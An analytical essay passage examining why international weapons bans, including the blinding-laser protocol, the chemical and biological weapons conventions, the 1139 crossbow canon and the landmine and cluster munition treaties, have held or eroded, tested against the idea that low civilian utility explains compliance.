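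Dazzlers are also outside the ban, because they are meant to impair vision only temporarily and Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling loss of vision with no prospect of recovery. But Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that dazzles at one range will blind at a closer one. The only blinding laser she knew any state had deployed was a "Laser Dazzle Sight", which Britain put on warships in the early 1980s and later gave up. When the protocol came into force, Human Rights Watch (1998) warned that the Pentagon's many new dazzler programmes could turn out to be "blinding laser weapons in disguise".

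Armies gave up only the use of weapons built to blind people with unenhanced vision. States kept the right to make and stockpile these weapons. Ten states wanted to prohibit production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Delegates even dropped an Austrian proposal that parties should consult each other about compliance. The protocol does not apply to civilian lasers because they are not weapons.

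### The record since 1995

The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. By 18 March 2025 it had 111 parties, compared with 128 for the convention as a whole, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Iran, North Korea and Syria are among the states outside the convention. The ban has held, as no state is known to have used a banned laser in war since 1995.

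It is less certain that states banned the weapon before anybody used it. An ICRC press release of 1998, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called it the first weapon since the exploding bullet in 1868 that states had outlawed before its deployment on the battlefield. But American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight of his left eye. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), the ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. But a rangefinder or targeting laser could have caused his injury, and the military doctors who wrote it up warned about the spread of those devices.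 In a paper on autonomous weapons, ICRC (2026) states more cautiously that the protocol prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread.

States still point lasers at one another's aircrews. In November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship Yantar directed lasers at the pilots of a British patrol aircraft tracking the ship, which the Royal Navy (2025) called "a reckless and dangerous act". TWZ's *Russian Spy Ship Targets Royal Air Force Jets With Laser* (2025) described the incident as part of a worrying new trend. The protocol probably does not cover it, because delegates in Vienna meant their rules for armed conflict, and an Austrian proposal to apply them in peacetime as well did not get into the text. Even in a war, shining a laser into a cockpit would break Article 1 only if the device was designed as a weapon to blind permanently. A dazzler or rangefinder would fall under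 the much weaker duty to take precautions.

Lasers that destroy objects are even further from what the ban covers. In August 2026 the American military used one to shoot down three drug cartel drones near the Mexican border (Stone 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). The ban permits most military uses of lasers, including those in both incidents, so neither is evidence that it is eroding.

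### Why the ban held

Low military value is the explanation with the most direct evidence. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons by 1995 without fully fielding one. People who worked on them told Human Rights Watch that the weapons would add little on a battlefield that already had accurate long-range missiles. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit, or by how much it had missed. Against a sniper, the laser apparently had to be exactly in line with the sniper's scope. Perry found little support for the weapons among senior officers, and one of his officials, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Both Human Rights Watch and Lodal had reasons to understate the weapons' value, since the former was campaigning for the ban and the latter was defending a decision already taken. But the failure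 to fully field one after decades of work supports their claims.

Dazzlers, the substitute that Crootof points to, further reduced what states gave up by accepting the ban. Some can blind at close range, so they do much of what the banned weapon would have done.

Armies also had something to gain from the ban. Human Rights Watch cites medical experts who estimated in 1990 that lasers could damage the eyes of a quarter to a half of soldiers fighting without eye protection. Participants at the ICRC's 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead in such weapons for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. If so, in the earlier inequality, R, the value of rivals' restraint, was large compared with m, the value of the weapon.

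Horror at the injury helped the campaign, but it cannot explain the outcome alone. Blinding soldiers was as horrifying in 1986 as in 1995, yet in 1986 the prospect moved hardly anyone, and Pentagon lawyers continued to argue that deliberate blinding was legal. The difference by 1995 was that the weapons were about to go on sale and members of Congress had begun asking about them. Horror has also not been enough to outlaw the use of incendiary weapons against soldiers. Unlike incendiaries, blinding lasers did nothing that was hard to do by other means, so officers who disliked the idea could give them up with little loss.

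The ban's narrow wording helps explain why states agreed to it more than why they complied. The American delegation wrote much of Article 1, and the United States probably would not have accepted a text that restricted rangefinders. But the United States cancelled the LCMS even though the Army's lawyers thought a narrow ban would not require it, and Doswald-Beck observed in 1996 that states were following the protocol's general purpose and not exploiting its exemption for lasers used against optics.

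Ease of detection does little to explain this ban. The protocol has no inspections, and Human Rights Watch conceded that some rangefinders and laser weapons might have nearly the same technical specifications. Blinding may be easy to prove afterwards, as Wallach says, but the case of the soldier in the Gulf shows that proving the injury does not establish whether a weapon caused it.

Demand for the weapons was real, so the ban had something to stop, but it was weak. The Army planned to spend $275 million on the LCMS, and the Marine Corps ranked a laser of its own fourteenth among 29 pieces of equipment it needed for close combat. But the Army lost its laser five weeks after the government signed the contract, and nothing suggests that it fought hard to save it. Companies were also marketing such weapons, though a sales leaflet shows only that a company hopes for buyers. The ban came before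 lighter and cheaper models could increase demand.

Low civilian utility also fits the case, but it explains little of the ban's success. Delegates who asked for exceptions mostly wanted them for military lasers. The protocol also restricts only the use and transfer of a weapon, so it would have had almost no effect on civilians even if hospitals had needed lasers as powerful as the ZM-87. Civilian uses would have mattered more if states had banned production, because inspectors would probably have had to visit companies that make ordinary lasers. The negotiators avoided this problem by leaving production out, so the ban's success is weak evidence that low civilian utility makes bans hold.

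## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) are a harder test of the claim than the laser protocol. They forbid states to make or keep the weapons as well as to use them, and the weapons share much of their science and equipment with the industries that make medicines, vaccines, pesticides and plastics. Both bans have held despite some very serious violations. About 190 states belong to each, and most of those able to make the weapons appear to have complied for decades. If bans lasted only where civilians had little use for the underlying technology, both conventions should have collapsed. The remaining question is whether civilian uses help to explain the violations.

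### From a ban on use to a rule about purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was the first lasting rule against both kinds of weapon. States agreed to it after gas had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. It banned the use of poison gas and germs in war but still let states make and stockpile them. Trabucco notes in a Hoover Institution essay that many states joined with heavy reservations. Most of these states kept the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first.

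Compliance with the protocol was mixed, even though no company lost a sale because of it. If civilian losses were what broke bans, this one should have been easy to keep. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use it against each other's troops. But Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. Ethiopia had no gas, and Iran had little or none for most of its war, so neither could threaten to retaliate in kind. The victim's ability to retaliate explains these outcomes better than the civilian value of chemicals, which was much the same for states that used gas and states that did not.

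A ban on possession is harder to write, because companies handle poisons every day and laboratories grow dangerous germs to make vaccines against them. Both conventions therefore use a general-purpose criterion, which forbids every agent or chemical unless its type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose. The biological convention covers germs and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The chemical convention exempts toxic chemicals meant for permitted purposes "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". These include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and police work such as riot control.

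A waterworks may therefore store tonnes of chlorine, but an air force that packs the same gas into bombs has made a chemical weapon. The rule also covers substances its drafters did not foresee. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), chemists began making it in laboratories in the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but gave up because the safe dose was too hard to control. The convention does not list epibatidine, but the director-general replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to harm people.

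With this wording, the ban itself deprives civilians of almost nothing, however useful the chemical is. As with the laser ban, what is banned has low civilian utility because the ban was carefully drafted. The checks needed to confirm that chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes can still burden civilians.

### How inspectors deal with a useful industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how much peaceful use they have and puts the strictest controls on those with the least.

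| Category | Peaceful use | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, a nerve agent | A state may hold at most one tonne of all these chemicals together, for research, medicine or protection, and may transfer them only to other parties |
| Schedule 2 | Some, in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks | States declare sites that handle more than a set amount, inspectors visit the larger ones, and trade with non-members is forbidden |
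| Schedule 3 | Large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, which companies use to make plastics | States declare plants making more than 30 tonnes a year, and exports to non-members need a certificate of peaceful use |
| Other organic chemicals | Mostly ordinary products | Any plant making more than 200 tonnes a year | States declare the plant, and inspectors may choose it for a visit |

The general-purpose criterion applies to every toxic chemical, whether or not it is listed. The lists determine only what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Chlorine is in none of the four categories. It is too common to schedule, and a plant that makes only chlorine is outside the last category because chlorine is not an organic chemical.

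The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025. Eleven handled Schedule 1 chemicals, 49 Schedule 2 and 10 Schedule 3, and the other 130 made unscheduled organic chemicals. Several thousand sites are open to inspection, so most companies rarely see an inspector. The organisation plans 210 visits in 2026 and 241 in 2027, though its head warned in March that rising costs and worsening security might keep it from finishing the 2026 programme. China has asked for reform of the industry inspections, according to a November 2025 statement by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

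Pressure from chemical companies to protect trade secrets shaped this system, and several governments ran practice inspections at working plants before the treaty was finished. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it later retreated from this. Under the final text, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but the host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms inspectors enter. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW also has a strict confidentiality policy for what its inspectors learn. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), a blog's reprint of a speech by the OPCW's deputy head, calls the policy essential because the inspections are so intrusive.

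Industry also gave states a reason to join. The convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it. When the United States Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical manufacturers' association supported the treaty and warned that staying out could cost its members about $600 million a year in exports. A large civilian market therefore increased the losses a country faced if it did not join. The usual form of the claim does not account for this effect. Civilian utility makes it harder to ban a product outright, but it can help a ban that permits civilian use and restricts trade with non-members.

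The convention also required states to destroy their existing weapons. Eight countries declared stocks totalling more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Japan is still clearing up shells that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far.

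The chemical agents stockpiled by the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest owners, had almost no civilian use, as the low-utility explanation would predict. But by the 1990s the agents also had little military value to either country, because both had nuclear weapons and faced opponents whose soldiers had protective suits. In 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, the two governments agreed to destroy most of their stocks.

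### Where states have broken the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both chemicals with little or no civilian use and chemicals that are extremely useful to civilians, which allows a comparison that most bans do not. If civilian utility makes a ban hard to keep, violations should be most common among the chemicals that civilians use most.

Chemical attacks in Syria involved chlorine far more often than sarin. The Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, collected 498 reports of chemical attacks there between December 2012 and April 2018 and judged 336 credible. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) found that about 89 per cent of the 336 involved chlorine and 7 per cent sarin. It attributed 98 per cent of them to Bashar al-Assad's government and the rest to the Islamic State group. An update, *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare*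 (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020), raised the total to 349 and dated the last attack to May 2019.

In August 2013 the Syrian army fired rockets filled with sarin at Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and killed between 1,000 and 1,400 people. Threatened with American air strikes, Syria joined the convention in October and gave up a declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes. The deal left out chlorine because Syrians also needed it for cleaning products and clean water, according to WHYY's *More than 300 chemical attacks launched during Syrian Civil War, study says*. Eight months after Ghouta, the army began using chlorine systematically against towns in the province of Hama. About 90 per cent of recorded chemical attacks came after August 2013.

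Chlorine accounts for a smaller share of the violations when they are measured by deaths instead of by number of attacks. It injured more than 5,000 people, but medical workers attributed only 188 deaths directly to it. Sarin killed at least five times that number in one night at Ghouta. The OPCW team that identifies perpetrators in Syria has now attributed seven incidents, of which four involved chlorine, two sarin and one mustard gas, so chemicals without civilian uses also make up a larger share of these incidents than of all the attacks counted. These seven are not a representative sample, because the team picks cases with good evidence.

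Syria also broke the ban on possessing nerve agents. By March 2026 inspectors had resolved only seven of 26 questions about what it had declared, and they still had to visit more than 100 sites. In May, with the help of the government that replaced Assad's, they found more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta. Assad's government had apparently hidden the weapons for a decade, and it did not need a civilian use for them to do so.

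In Ukraine, too, most reports concern a chemical with a lawful everyday use. Police forces use the tear gas CS against rioters, but the convention bans riot agents as a method of warfare. Ukraine says Russian forces have used munitions filled with riot agents and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. Ukraine's count had passed 10,000 by October 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. These figures come from one side in the war, but the OPCW has confirmed CS in several sets of battlefield samples, including some from a trench that Ukraine says a Russian drone attacked in September 2024.

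The OPCW has not said who used the gas, because its members have authorised it to identify perpetrators only in Syria. Russia denies using illegal munitions. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy dismissed Ukraine's 79-page report on the trench attack, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

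Each side also accuses the other of using chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical that armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and farmers now use to fumigate soil. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using it. Russia says that Ukrainian forces used it in January and April 2026, according to a Russian state media report by Алешин (2026), *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*. The OPCW's published reports on its visits to Ukraine have confirmed only CS.

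### Civilian use, or easy access and denial?

Civilian uses could lead to violations in two ways. One is that a government might refuse to obey a ban because obeying it would hurt industry or the public. That did not happen in either war. The convention allowed Syria to use chlorine to treat water and police forces to use tear gas, so civilians would have lost nothing from compliance. In the inequality used earlier, the civilian loss, c, was close to zero for both chlorine and sarin.

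Alternatively, civilian use could make violations easier, because an army can more easily obtain common chemicals and deny having used them. Schneider and Lütkefend favour this explanation. Chlorine was cheap, nobody controlled its sale, and Syria's existing industry could store and handle it. The army mostly delivered it in improvised munitions like the ones it already filled with explosives. Only three of the 336 attacks are known to have involved Soviet-era munitions made for chemical warfare. Chlorine also kills far fewer people than sarin, so attacks were less likely to make headlines abroad.

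Such evidence can be hard to preserve, as the OPCW found in Syria. It had asked the new authorities to safeguard 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, some of which might have counted as chemical weapons. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders.

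The penalties for chlorine attacks were probably light more because the attacks killed few people than because chlorine has civilian uses. The United States bombed Syrian government targets after a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018, after chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma. Hundreds of other chlorine attacks killed few people or none, and no air strikes followed. Governments seem to have responded more to the number of deaths and the pictures of the dead than to the kind of chemical. Attacks with a weak poison that had no civilian use might have gone unpunished just as often.

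Wide civilian use alone does not seem to be enough to produce violations. Industry makes phosgene in enormous quantities, and it was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, yet there is hardly any record of its use in either recent war. One likely reason is that companies mostly consume it in the plant where they make it, so it is far less available than chlorine.

The two gases also served different military purposes. Schneider and Lütkefend describe chlorine as part of a campaign to punish and drive out people in opposition-held towns, since the gas sinks into the basements where families shelter from shelling. Western intelligence services say Russian troops use tear gas to force soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. Both gases were useful to the armies concerned, which fits the explanation by military value.

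The comparison within the convention therefore gives the claim some support, but less than the raw counts suggest. One government carried out nearly all the Syrian attacks, so the 336 attacks are closer to one repeated decision than to 336 separate tests. The schedules also apply the strictest controls to the chemicals with the least civilian use, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of civilian use from that of weaker controls. But controls on chlorine are weak because civilians need so much of it. Civilian utility probably did contribute, by limiting how far states could restrict the raw material rather than by making anyone unwilling to give up the weapon.

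### Why states gave up biological weapons

The biological ban began with President Nixon's announcement on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He extended this to toxins a few months later. His advisers had judged that the weapons were of little use in battle. They take days to make anyone ill, their effect depends on the weather, and a disease may spread to the attacker's own side.

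American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could harm people over very large areas. But the United States already had nuclear weapons for attacks on that scale, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that the country would even gain, because developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help countries that could not afford nuclear weapons. The low military value of biological weapons depended on having a substitute, so a government without one could reasonably have judged them differently.

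Civilian uses had little to do with the decision. Vaccine makers and drug companies already grew microbes on a large scale in 1969, and nobody proposed to stop them. Genetic engineering, which made biology far more valuable to industry, arrived a few years later. Growing civilian use undermined the ban in the third case of the simple model, but it did not undermine this one, because the general-purpose criterion left all peaceful uses outside the ban, however large they became. The industry's growth did make it harder to check what laboratories were doing.

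The convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It has no inspectors. Britain, which had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, did not think verification was technically possible. The United States saw less need for verification because it had already given up its biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or its allies may hold a veto.

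### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three countries that kept the treaty's official documents, and it broke the treaty on a huge scale. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat ran dozens of sites, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992 described the programme to the British and Americans, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

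The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest evidence that low civilian utility is not sufficient for a ban to hold. Weapons that spread plague had no civilian use, but the Soviet Union built them anyway. One reason, according to people who worked in the programme, was that officials did not believe the Americans had stopped making theirs. Another was that nobody could check whether countries were complying, which is the case of hidden cheating in the simple model.

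Civilian industry did help the Soviet Union hide the programme. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use similar equipment, so satellite photographs of Biopreparat's buildings could not show what happened inside them. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites to clear up remaining suspicions. Russia asked for access to private companies in return, and in 1994 its officials visited Pfizer plants in the United States. The visits stopped soon afterwards, before the Russian army had opened its biological laboratories to visitors. The episode helped strengthen American drug companies' opposition to international inspection.

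### The failed protocol and the talks in 2026

The discovery of the Soviet programme persuaded many governments that the convention needed a way to check that its members complied. Between 1995 and 2001 they negotiated a protocol, which ran to about 200 pages in its final draft. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of them and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that the checks would not catch cheats and would put its biodefence research and its companies' confidential information at risk.

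The second objection reflected the views of the American drug industry, which had opposed routine visits throughout the talks. Drug companies saw a greater risk than chemical companies had accepted a few years earlier, because the microbe itself is often the trade secret, and an inspector who leaves with a tiny sample can in principle grow more of it. They also feared that a visit might make the public suspect them of making weapons. The chemical convention threatened trade penalties for chemical exporters whose governments stayed out, but no existing trade rule would have done the same to drug companies.

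Inspections were also expected to be less effective for biological weapons than for chemical ones. An army needs many tonnes of a chemical agent, which are difficult to hide. A state could make a biological weapon from a small stock, in equipment that also has peaceful uses, and clean the equipment before inspectors arrived. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the military and civilian forms of biological technology are harder to tell apart, and an inspector could learn more than the host wanted to show. Both problems come largely from the technology's civilian uses.

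It is hard to say how much industry secrecy contributed to the outcome. The Bush administration was sceptical of treaties, and in the same year it rejected the Kyoto Protocol and announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Military secrecy also mattered, because American agencies were running biological defence projects they did not want foreigners to see. But the companies' opposition left the biological weapons protocol without strong domestic supporters, whereas the chemical industry had pressed senators to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier.

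States are now trying again on a smaller scale. A working group has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the convention before a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress in August on a body to follow scientific developments, but had only five days of negotiation left to finish the group's report. The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the session by video that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, and warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are making biological weapons easier to obtain.

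The hardest dispute in August was over trade in biological materials, equipment and expertise. Some states want easier access to them for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon. Neither side wants to keep biological weapons or defends them as useful. The civilian utility of biological technology has not ended the ban in the more than fifty years since the treaty opened for signature, but it is still one of the main reasons states cannot agree on how to enforce it.

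## Weapons with little civilian use whose bans failed or eroded: crossbows, landmines and cluster munitions

Apart from some hunting with crossbows, civilians had no use for crossbows, landmines or cluster munitions. If low civilian utility were sufficient for a ban to hold, the bans on all three should have lasted. But medieval rulers openly employed crossbowmen after the Church had condemned them. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five European states left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines, and one of them, Lithuania, had already left the treaty that bans cluster munitions. Secrecy could explain the Soviet biological programme, since nobody could check what went on inside Biopreparat's buildings, but it cannot explain these cases.

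### The Church's canon of 1139

In April 1139 Pope Innocent II presided over a council of at least five hundred churchmen at the Lateran basilica in Rome. Its canon 29 prohibited the use of "that murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God" against Christians and Catholics, under penalty of anathema, the gravest form of excommunication (English text in Documenta Catholica Omnia, *Second Lateran Council*).

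The canon does not give class as a reason for the ban, though popular histories usually do. The website uCatholic, for example, says that the crossbow threatened the social order because a peasant with little training could use it to defeat a knight who had trained for years. That may have been a motive, but the canon also condemns archers, who needed years of practice, so fear of an easy weapon cannot account for the whole rule. A Polish scholarly article, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, also interprets the canon as a ban on both the bow and the crossbow in combat between Christians.

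Historians disagree about how far the canon reached. H. J. Schroeder, whose translation and notes appear in Medieval Sourcebook's *The Canons of the Second Lateran Council, 1123* (the council met in 1139), took the Latin word for crossbowmen to mean slingers. He also thought the canon was probably aimed at shooting contests that people bet on, not at war. But the council's canon 14 already forbids tournaments by name, and the canon's phrase "against Christians" is an odd way to describe a wager over a target. The council also renewed the Truce of God, which limited when Christians could fight one another, so a rule about weapons of war would not have been out of place.

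There is less doubt that the canon allowed bows and crossbows against non-Christians. Some later commentators on Church law also allowed them against Christians if the war was just. Nearly every ruler considered his own war just, so under this reading the ban prohibited little.

Rulers kept employing crossbowmen despite the ban. Richard I of England used them against Christian enemies in France, and he died in 1199 from a crossbow wound he received while besieging a French castle. In Magna Carta (1215), his brother John promised to send foreign crossbowmen home once peace returned, because his barons objected to hired soldiers. In 1346 the French king sent hired Genoese crossbowmen against the English at Crécy. The military history site We Are The Mighty claims that kings largely tried to obey the Church for a few years, but it gives no examples, and the Polish article concludes that the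 canon seems to have had no major impact. The ban failed by the definition used here, because it never restrained the people it addressed.

Crossbows had civilian uses. People hunted with them, and in the later Middle Ages townsmen formed clubs to shoot at targets. In the early sixteenth century English kings restricted ownership to wealthier men, partly to make everyone else practise with the longbow, so there must have been some private demand. But civilians lost almost nothing from canon 29, because it did not stop anyone from hunting with crossbows, and hunters also had bows, spears, nets and dogs.

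The case is still a weak test of the claim. The Church imposed the rule on rulers who had no agreement with one another, so a king who gave up his crossbowmen had no reason to expect his enemies to do the same. Nobody monitored compliance, and excommunication was the only penalty. If Schroeder was right, the canon was not a weapons ban. The modern treaties are better evidence, because governments signed them voluntarily, destroyed their stocks and in some cases changed their minds.

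### What the mine and cluster munitions treaties forbid

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it, whether that person is a soldier or a child, and it can keep working for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s, talks on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only modest limits, because any state could block a stronger text. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and the treaty came into force on 1 March 1999, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

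The parties may not make, obtain, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, or lay them even in a war of self-defence. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations to the treaty. This goes much further than the laser protocol, which left states free to make and store the banned weapon. However, the definition covers only mines that the victim sets off, so armies may keep mines that a soldier fires by remote control and mines designed to stop vehicles.

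Cluster munitions are shells, rockets and bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and then act much like landmines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also bans use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and requires parties to clear remnants from earlier wars. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Norway led the negotiations, which were also held outside the UN's consensus rules, a method some campaigners now propose for autonomous weapons.

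The landmine and cluster munition treaties don't require civilians to give anything up. Hunters and police officers use expanding bullets, which a much older rule bans in war, but nobody outside an army or armed group has a use for a weapon that maims whoever walks past. Civilians gain from these bans, since they are most of the victims. That makes the treaties a harder test of the low-civilian-utility explanation than a ban on something civilians merely don't need.

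### What the treaties achieved

The mine treaty has led 94 countries to destroy their entire stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift, which cites the campaigners' annual report Landmine Monitor 2026. Thirty-two parties have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The number of states with land contaminated by anti-personnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

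According to Mines Action Canada's summary of the equivalent report on cluster munitions, 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. That is everything the parties had reported owning, according to a paper the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) published for its review conference. No party is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred the weapons after joining.

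Casualty figures are a poorer guide to whether the bans work, because many people are hurt by explosives that armies left behind years earlier, and the total can rise even in a year when nobody lays a new mine. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020 and 10 per cent more than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by MAG, a British mine-clearing charity. About 84 per cent were civilians. Myanmar, which has never joined the treaty, had 1,891 casualties. Syria had 1,602, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase there to people returning home after the fall of Assad.

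Several of the largest military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, never joined either treaty. The United States had called for a mine ban in the 1990s but stayed out, arguing that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. In its latest reporting period, Landmine Monitor found new use of anti-personnel mines by the armed forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and by non-government groups in a dozen countries. Of those five states, only Ukraine belongs to the mine ban treaty. Someone not yet identified also appears to have laid mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which both belong to the treaty.

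Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that five countries, none of them parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. It also lists nine countries with evidence of production, including Poland, Romania, China and South Korea. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, one of the highest totals since campaigners began counting.

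### The withdrawals

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention, becoming the first state to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*. Its government argued that it could not give up any effective means of defending itself against Russia. That same month, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April.

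| State | Year it joined the mine treaty | Date it left |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five governments presented the decision as a response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland's government said in an official notice, carried by Counter-IED Report, that it had assessed its defence needs in a worse security environment. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, spoke of "a race for security", and when Poland's exit took effect he said the country aimed to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat. None of the governments complained that the treaty had burdened their civilians.

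Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. In July 2025 it therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty. Its foreign ministry says that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, and that their mass use since 2022 has given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The other parties rejected the move in Geneva that December, because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine had already missed its 2010 deadline for destroying several million Soviet-made mines. The withdrawal rule was meant to stop states from abandoning the ban in the middle of a war, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave beforehand.

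The departing states now plan to produce mines. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that Finland intends to make about a million, starting in 2028, at a cost of about $110 million. This would restore its stocks to their level before it joined the treaty. The government had not yet signed a contract, and it says it will not lay mines in peacetime. Poland planned to start making mines after leaving the treaty, place them along its eastern border and perhaps export some to Ukraine, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that by late November the Polish and Finnish plans together came to millions of mines. Lithuania also wants to produce them.

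States outside the treaties have also loosened their restraints. In late 2024 the Biden administration agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines as an exception to its own policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded that policy in December 2025, so American commanders may now use self-disarming mines anywhere in the world. Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. The United States and Turkey have both disclosed plans to supply these weapons to Ukraine.

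### The threat changed and civilian utility did not

Comparing the same country at different times avoids some of the problems of comparing different weapons. Finland and Poland joined the mine treaty in 2012 and began to leave it in 2025. Anti-personnel mines gained no civilian use in that time, so a change in civilian utility cannot have caused the reversal. The likelihood of a land war with Russia rose, which made a cheap weapon that slows infantry more valuable.

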